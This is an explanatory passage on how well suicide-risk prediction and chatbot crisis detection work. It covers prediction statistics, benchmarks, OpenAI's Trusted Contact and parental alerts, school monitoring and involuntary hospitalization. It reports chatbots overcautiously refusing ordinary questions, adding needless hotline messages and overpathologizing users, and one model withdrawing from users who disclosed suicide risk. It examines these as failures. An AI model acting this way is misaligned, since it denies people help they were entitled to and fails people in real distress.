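Clinicians miss many people too. Whiting and Fazel cite a ten-year national survey of psychiatric services in England and Wales, in which clinicians at the last contact had judged more than three quarters of the people who died by suicide to be at low or no risk.

Many people who die by suicide had said no when asked about suicidal thoughts. Riblet and colleagues report results for a short version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used questionnaire. Patients screened positive if they answered yes to any of three questions about the intensity of suicidal thoughts and past self-harm. Among people leaving an emergency department, those who died by suicide within three months were 10.3 times as likely as the others to have screened positive, and 0.7 times as likely to have screened negative.

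Those two ratios together imply a sensitivity of about 32% and a specificity of about 97%. So roughly two thirds of the people who died had answered no to all three questions, and this was one of the best instruments in the review. (Because of rounding in the published ratios, the share could be anywhere from about 63% to 73%.)

Some of the people who were missed probably hid their suicidal thoughts. Others may have had none that day and become suicidal later. Pokorny considered misses inevitable for both reasons. A better questionnaire might help a few more people answer openly, but it can't detect suicidal thoughts that haven't begun.

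### The defense of prediction models

Gregory Simon and his colleagues had built one of the main models the critics had in mind, using the records of seven US health systems with about 8 million members (*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 2018). Spittal and colleagues report that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides within 90 days of a visit. The suicide rate after these visits was therefore more than 17 times the rate after the others. In their table, the model's PPV is 0.3%, or about one suicide for every 330 flagged visits.

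Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019) replied to Belsher's review in a letter, *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models*. Simon (2018) had earlier compared using such a score to driving with a warning light in the car's mirror, which is useful, "but my hands stay on the wheel." On this view, a flag prompts a clinician to look more closely, and the clinician still makes the decision. That makes a low PPV more acceptable, as long as clinicians keep checking flags after hundreds of false positives.

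Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, accept more of the criticism. They write that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good. But they think nobody can yet judge how useful better tools might be, because that depends on how well preventive treatments work, and that evidence doesn't exist. They want researchers to tie each tool to a specific clinical decision and judge it by *net benefit*, which weighs the good done for true cases against the harm from false alarms. They also suggest screening in stages and using models to match patients to treatments.

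The most detailed defense comes from a group at Oxford. Whiting and Fazel argue that the reviews by Carter, by Belsher and by a third team overstated their conclusions. (Fazel helped develop some of the models in this debate. Carter is likewise an author of Spittal's review and of one of the guidelines it supports, so neither side is a neutral referee.)

One of their complaints is that the critics compared models with perfection instead of with clinicians. Hospitals have to decide whom to admit and whom to call back, and without a model they rely on clinicians' judgment, which missed more than three quarters of the deaths in the national survey. This is a strong point, but the survey figure alone can't settle the comparison, because it doesn't show how many survivors the clinicians had rated as high risk. Some patients rated as high risk may also have survived because they got more care.

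Corke and colleagues compared machine learning with clinicians more directly. The odds of suicide were 11.6 times as high in the high-risk group as in the lower-risk group when machine learning chose the groups, and 4.7 times as high when clinicians did. But the margins of error overlap widely, from 6.0 to 22.3 for machine learning and from 2.1 to 10.9 for clinicians. The analysis also left out tests of finished models on new patients, where machine learning often does worse. Models may well be better than unaided judgment, but these results don't establish that they are.

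Whiting and Fazel also argue that whether a PPV is too low depends on what happens after the flag. US guidelines suggest considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a 7.5% chance of a heart attack or similar event within ten years. More than 90 of every 100 such people would not have the event in that time even without the pills. Few people object, because the pills are cheap, fairly safe and known to work. Suicide prevention has less to offer after a flag, as Kessler and colleagues point out, but the same reasoning applies. Economic models suggest that even a PPV below 1% can justify a cheap intervention.

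They argue less convincingly that a high *negative predictive value* (NPV) could let services safely screen out people at low risk. NPV is the share of unflagged people who don't have the outcome, and when the outcome is rare, it is high whatever the test does. In Pokorny's study, 99.1% of the lower-risk patients did not die by suicide. If he had rated all 4,800 patients as low risk without examining anyone, the figure would have been 98.6%. His ratings would have screened out 37 of the 67 patients who died.

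The last complaint is about *calibration*, or how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 1,000 people a 1% risk, about ten of them should have the outcome. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that models should report probabilities like this and leave the cutoff to doctors and patients, because sorting people into "high" and "low" risk treats those just above and just below the cutoff as if they were very different. They describe OxSATS, an 11-item calculator for people who have come to hospital after self-harm, as a good example of this approach. They add that a model is useful only if it improves patient outcomes, and they knew of no study that had tested this for any suicide model.

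In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that, of 167 models, researchers had tested only 14 on outside data and had assessed calibration during development for only 15. They still identified five models that performed well on new data, including Simon's model and Fazel's OxMIS, and concluded that blanket criticism of suicide prediction is not "evidence-based".

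A model that is well calibrated overall can still be inaccurate at the top of the scale. Simon's models overestimated the risk of suicide death by two to four times for the highest-scoring 0.5% of visits, whose patients a clinic would call first.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither claims to have a model that can predict which patients will die by suicide. They disagree about whether sorting patients by risk is worth doing anyway.

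### What guidelines tell clinicians to do

Guidelines in several countries mostly match the critics' position. In 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised against using tools to predict who will harm themselves again. It recommended that a mental health professional instead talk with the patient about why they harmed themselves, assess their needs and offer care to meet them. NHS England repeated the advice on prediction tools in 2025, and a guideline for Australia and New Zealand also recommends against allocating care by risk category. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* (2025) describes psychiatry as perhaps now in a "post-prediction" world, in which policy focuses on safety planning, which means working out with patients what they will do if a crisis comes.

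Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE relied on an evidence review that included only two studies of such models. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 such studies and see no reason to change NICE's advice.

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that mental health services screen every patient over 12 for suicidal thoughts. This can look like the opposite of the NICE advice, but it isn't. Asking patients whether they are having suicidal thoughts is a way to find out about the present, and a clinician can respond to the answer without estimating anyone's chance of dying. (For general primary care, the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk.)

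### Recognizing distress and forecasting death

Most chatbot detectors have a task closer to the Joint Commission's than to Pokorny's. If a user writes that they want to die, the evidence is already in the conversation. The detector doesn't have to predict whether the user will lose a job next month, start treatment or change their mind. Developers can also check its results within days by having clinicians read the same text, while checking a suicide prediction may take years.

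Detecting a crisis can therefore be far more accurate than predicting suicide. In the audit of the Ash chatbot, the grader had a PPV of 55% even though only 1% of conversations involved a crisis. Its likelihood ratio was about 119, compared with about 10 for the suicide-prediction algorithms. The sample was small, but even the lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity give a ratio of about 28. Belsher's 1% describes how well algorithms predict suicide, so it isn't evidence that chatbots can't recognize suicidal users.

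The same contrast appears within psychiatry. Fernandes and colleagues (2018), one of the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, used software to identify suicidal thoughts and attempts in psychiatric records. Its sensitivity was 98%, twice that of the forecasts. Its PPV was 83%, only slightly higher than the 78% that flagging everyone would have given, because 78% of the sample were true cases.

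PPV is low again when someone treats a detector's flag as a forecast. Fazel and Runeson (2020), in *Suicide*, put the risk of dying by suicide after an attempt at 1.6% over the first year and 3.9% over five years. Even a detector that identified every recent attempt without error would therefore have a PPV of 1.6% for death by suicide within a year.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 chatbot users and clinicians confirm that 900 of them were suicidal, a PPV of 90%. If those 900 had the same risk as people who have attempted suicide, which is probably too high for most of them, about 14 would die by suicide within a year. The same flags would have a PPV of about 1.4% as predictions of death. A journalist could then report that the detector was wrong 98.6% of the time, even though it was working very well.

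Sensitivity changes in the same way, because a detector that catches 90% of suicidal conversations can't flag a user who never has one. If a third of the users who later died by suicide had such a conversation with the chatbot, the detector would have flagged about 30% of them. Nobody knows the true share, since people may be more open with a chatbot than with a doctor, but they may also not use one in their worst week.

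Some chatbot tests sort users into low, medium and high risk. This is harmless for a simulated user, because the designers decide what the user is thinking. With real people, the levels can describe what someone has said, such as whether they mentioned a plan, but they sound like predictions of who will die. Clinicians also find it hard to assign the levels consistently, as the ratings for K-Bench showed.

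A chatbot can decide how to reply without forecasting a user's suicide risk. Nielssen and colleagues argue that any help given to high-risk patients must be harmless enough for the many who would have survived without it. If such help works, it is hard to justify withholding it from low-risk patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. They therefore recommend good care for all patients. Whiting and Fazel reply that mental health services don't have the resources to offer therapy to every patient who has harmed themselves, so they must choose who receives it. That is a serious problem for a hospital. A chatbot developer can give every user a careful reply but has to ration human attention, so the argument over prediction matters much more when a flag would send a case to a person.

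### Fewer bad replies and lives saved

The other tempting mistake is to read a 65% fall in bad replies as a 65% fall in deaths, or even to assume that the two fall in any fixed proportion. The connection depends on how much harm one bad reply does:

deaths prevented = bad replies avoided × extra risk of death from a bad reply

Nobody seems to have measured the last number. Suppose 100,000 people in crisis each get one reply that matters, and their risk of dying by suicide within a year is 1.6% after a good reply and twice that after a bad one. The old model gives a bad reply to 5% of them and the new model to 1.75%, or 65% fewer.

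| | Old model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 5,000 | 1,750 | 65% |
| Deaths within a year | 1,680 | 1,628 | 3% |

Deaths fall by only 3% because most of the people who die had received a good reply. That is still 52 lives saved, which would make better training well worth doing. If a bad reply raised the risk by 10% instead of doubling it, the same improvement would save about five lives. If the new model's good replies were also more helpful than the old model's, the new model could save many more lives, but counting bad replies wouldn't show that benefit.

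Researchers couldn't easily confirm any of this from death figures. By the same sample-size formula used for rare failures, they would have to follow about 940,000 people in crisis per model for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 1,680 to 1,628 deaths per 100,000.

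## When a model treats ordinary talk as a crisis

A developer can reduce bad replies to suicidal users by training the model to treat more conversations as crises, but this makes its replies to other people worse. Someone who is grieving, writing a novel, researching suicide prevention or just having a bad week may get a hotline number they don't need, a refusal, or a sudden switch from a friendly tone to a scripted one. Developers can't detect this problem with a test set made up only of true crises.

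These mistakes could easily affect more people than the crises do. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the model gave a needless crisis message to one in 500 of the others, about 2 million people would get one. The same arithmetic produced the 9,995 false alarms in the million-message example.

Models will mostly make these mistakes in conversations about sensitive subjects, but those are common too. In the public ChatGPT conversations that McBain and colleagues labeled, mentions of mental health were 23 times as common as explicit requests for help. If a model overreacted to one in 20 of the conversations that only mentioned mental health, its needless crisis replies would outnumber the requests for help, and only some of those requests would be crises.

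### Harmless questions about suicide

*Beyond Simulations*, the study that audited the Ash chatbot, also asked Ash and six general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The questions came from earlier work by McBain and others, in which clinicians had rated the risk of each. A language model then judged whether each reply answered the question. If someone asks how many people in the US die by suicide each year, a direct reply gives the number, while a less direct one might call it an important question and ask what prompted it.

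| Risk of the question | Ash | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 36–63% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 55–69% | 89–93% |
| Medium | 18% | 13–19% | 62–69% |
| High | 0% | 0–2% | 34–79% |
| Very high | about 0% | 0% | 0–14% |

(The figures are the share of replies that answered directly.)

*Beyond Simulations* suggests that Ash may hold back on low-risk questions because it adjusts to risk, follows a generally cautious policy, or avoids the subject indiscriminately. The first explanation doesn't fit the results well, because a model that adjusted to risk should answer the safest questions most directly, and Ash answered them less often than the medium-risk ones.

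However, the percentages imply that only four of the 30 questions were in the very-low-risk group, so the way those few happened to be worded could explain much of the result. Asking why someone wants to know is also more natural in a mental health app than in a general assistant. No clinicians rated whether the replies were appropriate. The GPT-5 models have the opposite problem. They handled the harmless questions perfectly by this measure, but they also gave direct answers to many questions that clinicians considered high-risk.

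### Withdrawing from people at risk

A change of tone can also hurt people who really are in trouble. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had 43 US clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or past self-harm, one per message and in an order that varied by client. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and labeled the model's reply before continuing, producing 829 labeled replies.

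Only 14% of the replies invited the user to keep talking about the problem. When a client disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure came in the first message and 0.8% if it came in the seventh. The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, and it nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support. A test that scored only those three behaviors would have shown the model improving. Clinicians would generally want the model to encourage the user to keep talking, since asking about suicidal thoughts doesn't seem to cause them and may reduce them.

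The study covers one model, which Judd and colleagues describe as competitive with GPT-4o mini, and only one clinician judged each reply. The number of risk factors also increased at the same rate as the number of messages, so it's unclear whether the model withdrew because of the risk or because the conversation was getting longer. Equally long conversations about something harmless would have helped to separate the two. Because all the clients were at risk, the study doesn't measure false alarms.

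### How people experience crisis messages

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Their broad definition of refusal included a polite change of subject. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

Some of these refusals were responses to very ordinary talk. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. When a woman was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her. She later switched to another company's model. One professional worried that giving only a crisis number could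 make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

The ratings were less negative than these stories. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated a set of example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so typical refusals might have scored higher.

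*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person gave up and went to sleep, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

The absence of hotline calls among 53 people doesn't show that hotline messages never work. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a true call rate of up to about 6%, and the limit is higher if only some of them received a referral. About 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% went on to use a coping skill, talk to someone they knew or seek professional care.

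Some papers make stronger claims with less evidence. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted disclaimers and referrals cause a distinct kind of psychological harm, which may raise the risk of physical harm, but it is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure either.

The surveys by Tang and by Ajmani are small, and their participants chose to take part. Both also recruited users who go to chatbots for emotional support, so we know very little about how a novelist or a public health student reacts to an unexpected crisis message.

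### A model that always gives a hotline number

Suppose a model answers every message with the same paragraph, saying it is sorry the user is struggling and giving a hotline number. The Ash audit counted a failure only when a user in crisis received no crisis resources, so this model would have had no failures in the audit's 20,000 conversations. It would probably also pass a test that, like OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, checks only for disallowed content.

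More detailed scoring helps a little. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores crisis replies on a five-point scale, and the requirements for the top mark include offering resources suited to the user's age and location. The fixed paragraph would lose points for being generic. On DistressBench or VERA-MH, it would lose more for failing to calm the situation or ask about the danger. But these penalties are for poor crisis care, so a model that gave excellent crisis care to everyone, including people asking for help with a crime novel, could get full marks on any test that contained only crises.

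Adding harmless conversations changes the picture, as these made-up scores show.

| Model | Good replies to crises | Good replies to harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone as in crisis | 100% | 0% |
| Overcautious | 97% | 80% |
| Discerning | 95% | 99% |

The models rank in this order on a test with only crises and in the reverse order on a test with only harmless conversations. The no-risk cases in VERA-MH and K-Bench are most useful if developers report results on them separately, because an overall average can hide a poor result.

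### Matched harmless conversations

The harmless conversations have to resemble crises, because almost any model can answer a request for a recipe without mentioning a hotline. The best comparison is a pair of conversations that share a subject, have similar wording and length, and differ only in the details that make one a crisis. For example, a widower might write in both that he can't imagine life without his wife, but hint in only one that he doesn't intend to go on living. A model that reacts only to the sad words will treat both conversations the same way.

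Anthropic's single-message tests on suicide and self-harm come close to measuring this, because they include harmless and ambiguous requests as well as clearly risky ones. More general tests measure *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two of them, XSTest (214 requests) and OR-Bench (962 requests). A language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the score is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

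A refusal rate misses some overreactions. If a model answers a student's question in full and then adds a paragraph of hotline numbers, the reply would probably count as a direct answer. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) defines refusal more broadly, to include directing the user elsewhere, so the same model could look much worse on it. Models can also overreact without refusing or mentioning a hotline. *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades "overpathologizing", or treating normal emotions as symptoms. Its milder cases include speculating that the user has a personality disorder, and its worst include recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence. It would make sense to count needless hotline numbers, refusals and changes of tone separately, because they probably don't do equal harm.

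Matched harmless conversations are a hard test set, so a model's failure rate on them doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Some labels will also be debatable, because a story about suicide may be purely fictional or may be about the person writing it.

Developers can plot each model as a point on a chart, with its score for safe replies to risky requests on one axis and its score for helpful replies to harmless requests on the other. A model that has only become more cautious scores higher on the first axis and lower on the second. A *Pareto improvement* is a gain on at least one axis without a loss on the other.

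OpenAI included a chart like this in the system card for GPT-6 Astra and reported a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". This is good evidence that Astra's higher safety scores don't come from caution alone. But the chart combines many subjects, so it doesn't show how often Astra gives a hotline number to someone who is only grieving.

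Anthropic's results show that a model can do well on one of the two errors and worse on the other, so either score alone can be misleading. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some worsening in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely fixed by changing the standing instructions on its website. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

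### Whether an unneeded hotline number does any harm

Many people would accept these false alarms because anyone can ignore a hotline number they don't need, but a person in crisis who isn't given one may die. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally favored referring people to human help, even though they knew it could feel like abandonment. ChatGPT's advice to seek help angered one user, who later decided the advice had been right.

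*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* provides the best support for this view. It surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. At least 72% of those who had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis help thought that chatbots should make such suggestions. Participants also ranked six replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. The top-ranked reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources.

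Participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year had the strongest preference for giving resources or connecting the person to a human over continuing the conversation. This preference almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people least likely to need a hotline number may therefore mind it least. But they were judging a reply to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, and they might feel differently if a chatbot mistook their own bad day for a crisis.

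The same survey also has evidence on the other side. Four in five participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those said chatbots shouldn't give them. People who got more of these replies also reported worse outcomes, though this is only a correlation. The survey found no link between chatbots suggesting professional or crisis help and users contacting a professional, but the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate effect. Users whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. If hotline messages do little good even for people who need them, a small downside for everyone else matters more.

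None of these studies distinguishes between replies that add a hotline number to a full answer and replies that give the number instead of an answer. Nearly all the complaints are about replies that didn't give people what they had asked for, so the claim that a needless number does little harm is most believable when the model also answers the question. A developer could check this by adding the number to a random half of harmless conversations on sensitive subjects and comparing how many users in each half keep talking.

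## Alerting other people: false alarms and missed cases

A hotline number only helps people who call it, so developers have started sending alerts to other people, such as a user's mother. A user can ignore a hotline number they don't need, but they can't take back an alert that has already been sent. A company may send an alert about someone who is in no danger, or fail to send one about someone who is.

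### Trusted Contact and alerts to parents

OpenAI's alert feature for adults is called Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a post of May 7, and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature stays off unless they do.
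2. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user seems to be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI tries to finish this in under an hour.
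5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in. It contains no transcript and no details of the chat.

The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The third step, notifying the user, is the most unusual. OpenAI promises that no reviewer will see the conversation and nobody will contact the user's friend unless the user has received the notice. Users therefore know before a human gets involved and have a chance to speak to the friend themselves. But a false alarm has a downside for the user even if the reviewers reject it. Someone writing a sad short story, for example, will already have learned that a stranger may read it.

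*Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the older alerts to parents, which OpenAI launched in September 2025. A parent and a teenager first have to link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. After that, alerts are on unless the parent turns them off. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the situation and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

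Neither system routinely calls the police. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement in early September 2025, citing privacy. By the end of that month, it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there is an imminent threat to life and it can't reach a parent.

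OpenAI admits that its alerts to parents and to trusted contacts can be wrong. It wrote that it might alert parents "when there isn't real danger" but thought this was better than staying silent. In its sample message to a trusted contact, it warns that the alert may not reflect what the user is feeling.

The announcements and the help page contain no figures on how often this happens. They don't give the number of people who have signed up, the number of conversations the software flags, the share of those that reviewers reject, the number of alerts sent, or an estimate of how many suicidal users the software misses. OpenAI must already have some of this information, since each flag a reviewer rejects is a recorded false alarm. It could learn more by asking contacts afterwards whether the alert was warranted.

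Most of the missed cases will probably be people who never signed up. To reach someone in crisis, every step has to work:

share reached = share enrolled × share flagged × share that reviewers approve × share whose contact responds

Suppose the software flags 90% of enrolled users in crisis, reviewers approve 90% of those cases, and 80% of contacts see the message and get in touch. The system then reaches about 65% of enrolled users in crisis. If only one in ten people in crisis has enrolled, it reaches 6.5% of them all. A perfect detector and perfect reviewers would raise that only to 8%. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever few people enroll.)

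Even low enrollment could mean a lot of work for reviewers. If one in a hundred of the estimated 1.5 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent had a trusted contact, and the software flagged them all, reviewers would have to look at 15,000 people a week, or about 90 an hour around the clock, in addition to any false alarms.

### School monitoring software

American schools have used similar alerts for years, and some of their records are public. Thousands of districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others.

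The clearest figures come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle's software alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student believed the software had flagged her because she was editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

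By the officials' judgment, a little over a third of the alerts were worth having. Gaggle also looks for violence, nudity and other problems, so this share isn't a PPV for suicide risk. Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software mistakenly flagged their pictures for nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

Gaggle was still an improvement on the district's older keyword filter. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use* quotes a district official who said the older filter had produced 546,572 keyword detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false because the filter couldn't take context into account. Staff found Gaggle's alerts overwhelming too, and the district's leader apologized to them.

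School officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they are right, the software may have saved lives, which would justify a few hundred pointless conversations with students. But the claim is hard to check, because nobody knows what the students would have done or whether a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway. Student journalists and artists sued the district in 2025, alleging that the monitoring was unconstitutional. By that October, the district had replaced Gaggle with another monitoring program without a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025).

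*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, schools in one year, about 10% of the total. One was a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor there defended even the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know.

That defense works best when the person who gets the alert is kind and discreet and the alert reveals nothing else. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that at least six Vancouver students may have been outed to school officials after they wrote about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. Leaving transcripts out of alerts, as OpenAI does, should reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a worried parent may well demand to read the conversation.

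The same article cites a 2023 report by the research organization RAND that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring. Benjamin Boudreaux, a coauthor, points out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counselors to respond to them.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that anyone could sign up for. It scanned the public tweets of every account a user followed and emailed the user if a tweet contained a phrase that suggested distress. Samaritans did not ask permission from the people whose tweets were scanned, or tell them when the app sent an alert about them.

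Critics objected that a bully or stalker could sign up and receive an email whenever the victim was most distressed. Samaritans suspended the app nine days after launching it and later closed it for good.

A low error rate wouldn't have answered this objection, because an accurate alert can do more damage than a false one if it goes to someone who wishes the person harm. Trusted Contact avoids most of this problem because the person at risk chooses who receives the alert. Parental alerts avoid less of it. A teenager can refuse to link accounts but may have little choice in practice, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents.

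Facebook went further than either by involving the police. In 2017, it began using software to scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, and users couldn't opt out. Trained staff reviewed what the software flagged and asked local emergency services to check on people who seemed to be in immediate danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year.

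That number is a poor measure of accuracy. It doesn't distinguish people who were about to attempt suicide from people who were surprised to find an officer at the door, and it leaves out everyone the software missed. Calling the police also makes a false alarm more harmful. A friend who gets a mistaken message can phone and find out that everything is fine. Police officers can do that too, but in the United States they usually arrive armed, and they can take someone to a hospital against their will.

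### Police, lost trust and silence

Some of the worst outcomes of school monitoring came from alerts about supposed threats to others, not suicide. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who, in a chat with friends, made an offensive joke about killing people. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the software is meant to catch problems before they become a matter for the police, and that the school had not used it that way.

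Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the software's alert was only the first step in her case. The harm an alert does depends at least as much on the rules its recipient must follow as on the software that sends it.

Alerts about self-harm can also lead to involuntary hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to hospitalization under the Baker Act, a state law. Some of those children may have been in great danger, but a hospitalization doesn't prove that an alert was right, and no published figure shows how many of the children would have been safe at home. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic and unhelpful.

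Someone who has been through a false alarm may plausibly keep quiet next time, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, cite a study in which psychiatric patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards, and another that linked a sense of coercion to lower satisfaction with care. They also quote Dainius Püras, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, who wrote in 2017 that forced treatment had left many people "fearful of seeking help". None of this shows how many people keep quiet because of a false alarm. Patients who felt coerced may also have been more ill to begin with, which could explain their higher risk.

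If chatbot users learned that some words trigger an alert and stopped using them, the number of flagged conversations would fall, and the developer might think that fewer people were in crisis.

### A study of borderline hospital cases

Emanuel and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about hospitalization itself. They studied 16,630 cases from 2014 to 2023 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In each case, an emergency doctor had to decide whether an adult aged 18 to 64 was a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness. If the doctor decided they were, the hospital could hold them for up to five days, or longer with a court's approval.

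Simply comparing patients who were hospitalized with those who were released would be misleading, because doctors try to hospitalize the patients in greatest danger. Those patients could do worse afterwards even if the hospital had helped them.

Emanuel and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some doctors hospitalize patients far more readily than others. Doctors at the 5th percentile hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, and those at the 95th hospitalized 93%. An emergency doctor who finishes with one patient takes the most urgent case waiting, so which doctor a patient gets is largely luck. Patients seen by doctors with high and low hospitalization rates should therefore be otherwise similar, at least within the same hospital and shift.

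Suppose 1,000 patients see the lenient doctors and 1,000 similar patients see the strict ones. The strict doctors hospitalize 290 more people. If three more of their patients die, then hospitalization caused about three deaths among those 290 people, or one in a hundred. Economists call this an *instrumental variable* method. It relies on chance to assign patients to doctors, as a coin toss would assign them to groups in an experiment.

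The method measures the effect only for "judgment calls", patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. They make up about 43% of the people evaluated. For them, Emanuel and colleagues estimate these outcomes over the next three months:

| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

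Hospitalization therefore nearly doubled both risks. It also lowered employment and earnings, and led more people to enter a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. Emanuel and colleagues think this disruption may explain some of the harm. They found no sign that hospitalization led people to use much more outpatient care or take their medication more reliably.

These results are alarming, but they don't show that involuntary hospitalization is harmful in general. The *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* that accompanies the study and a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, both stress that the results apply only to judgment calls, where some doctors would hospitalize the patient and others wouldn't. The most obviously suicidal patients, whom every doctor would hospitalize, might benefit a great deal.

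The study has other limits. The deaths include accidental overdoses, so the table doesn't show suicides separately. The county also hospitalizes a large share of the people its doctors evaluate (78% in this sample), so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere. And because the study excluded anyone under 18, it isn't direct evidence about the children in Polk County.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer rejects the whole design, arguing that the hospitalized patients may have been more severely ill than the released ones and that the method can't correct for this. He describes judgment calls as patients about whom two doctors had disagreed, but a single doctor decided each case, and the study compared the patients of stricter and more lenient doctors. Differences in severity would bias the result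 only if the stricter doctors had received sicker patients. Emanuel and colleagues tested for this using observable traits, such as age, sex, education and past arrests. Those traits predicted whether a patient was hospitalized but not how strict the patient's doctor was.

The study acknowledges a more serious worry. Its method assumes that strict doctors affect patients only through the decision to hospitalize. If they also treat people more brusquely in the emergency room, some of the harm might come from that, and no test can rule it out completely.

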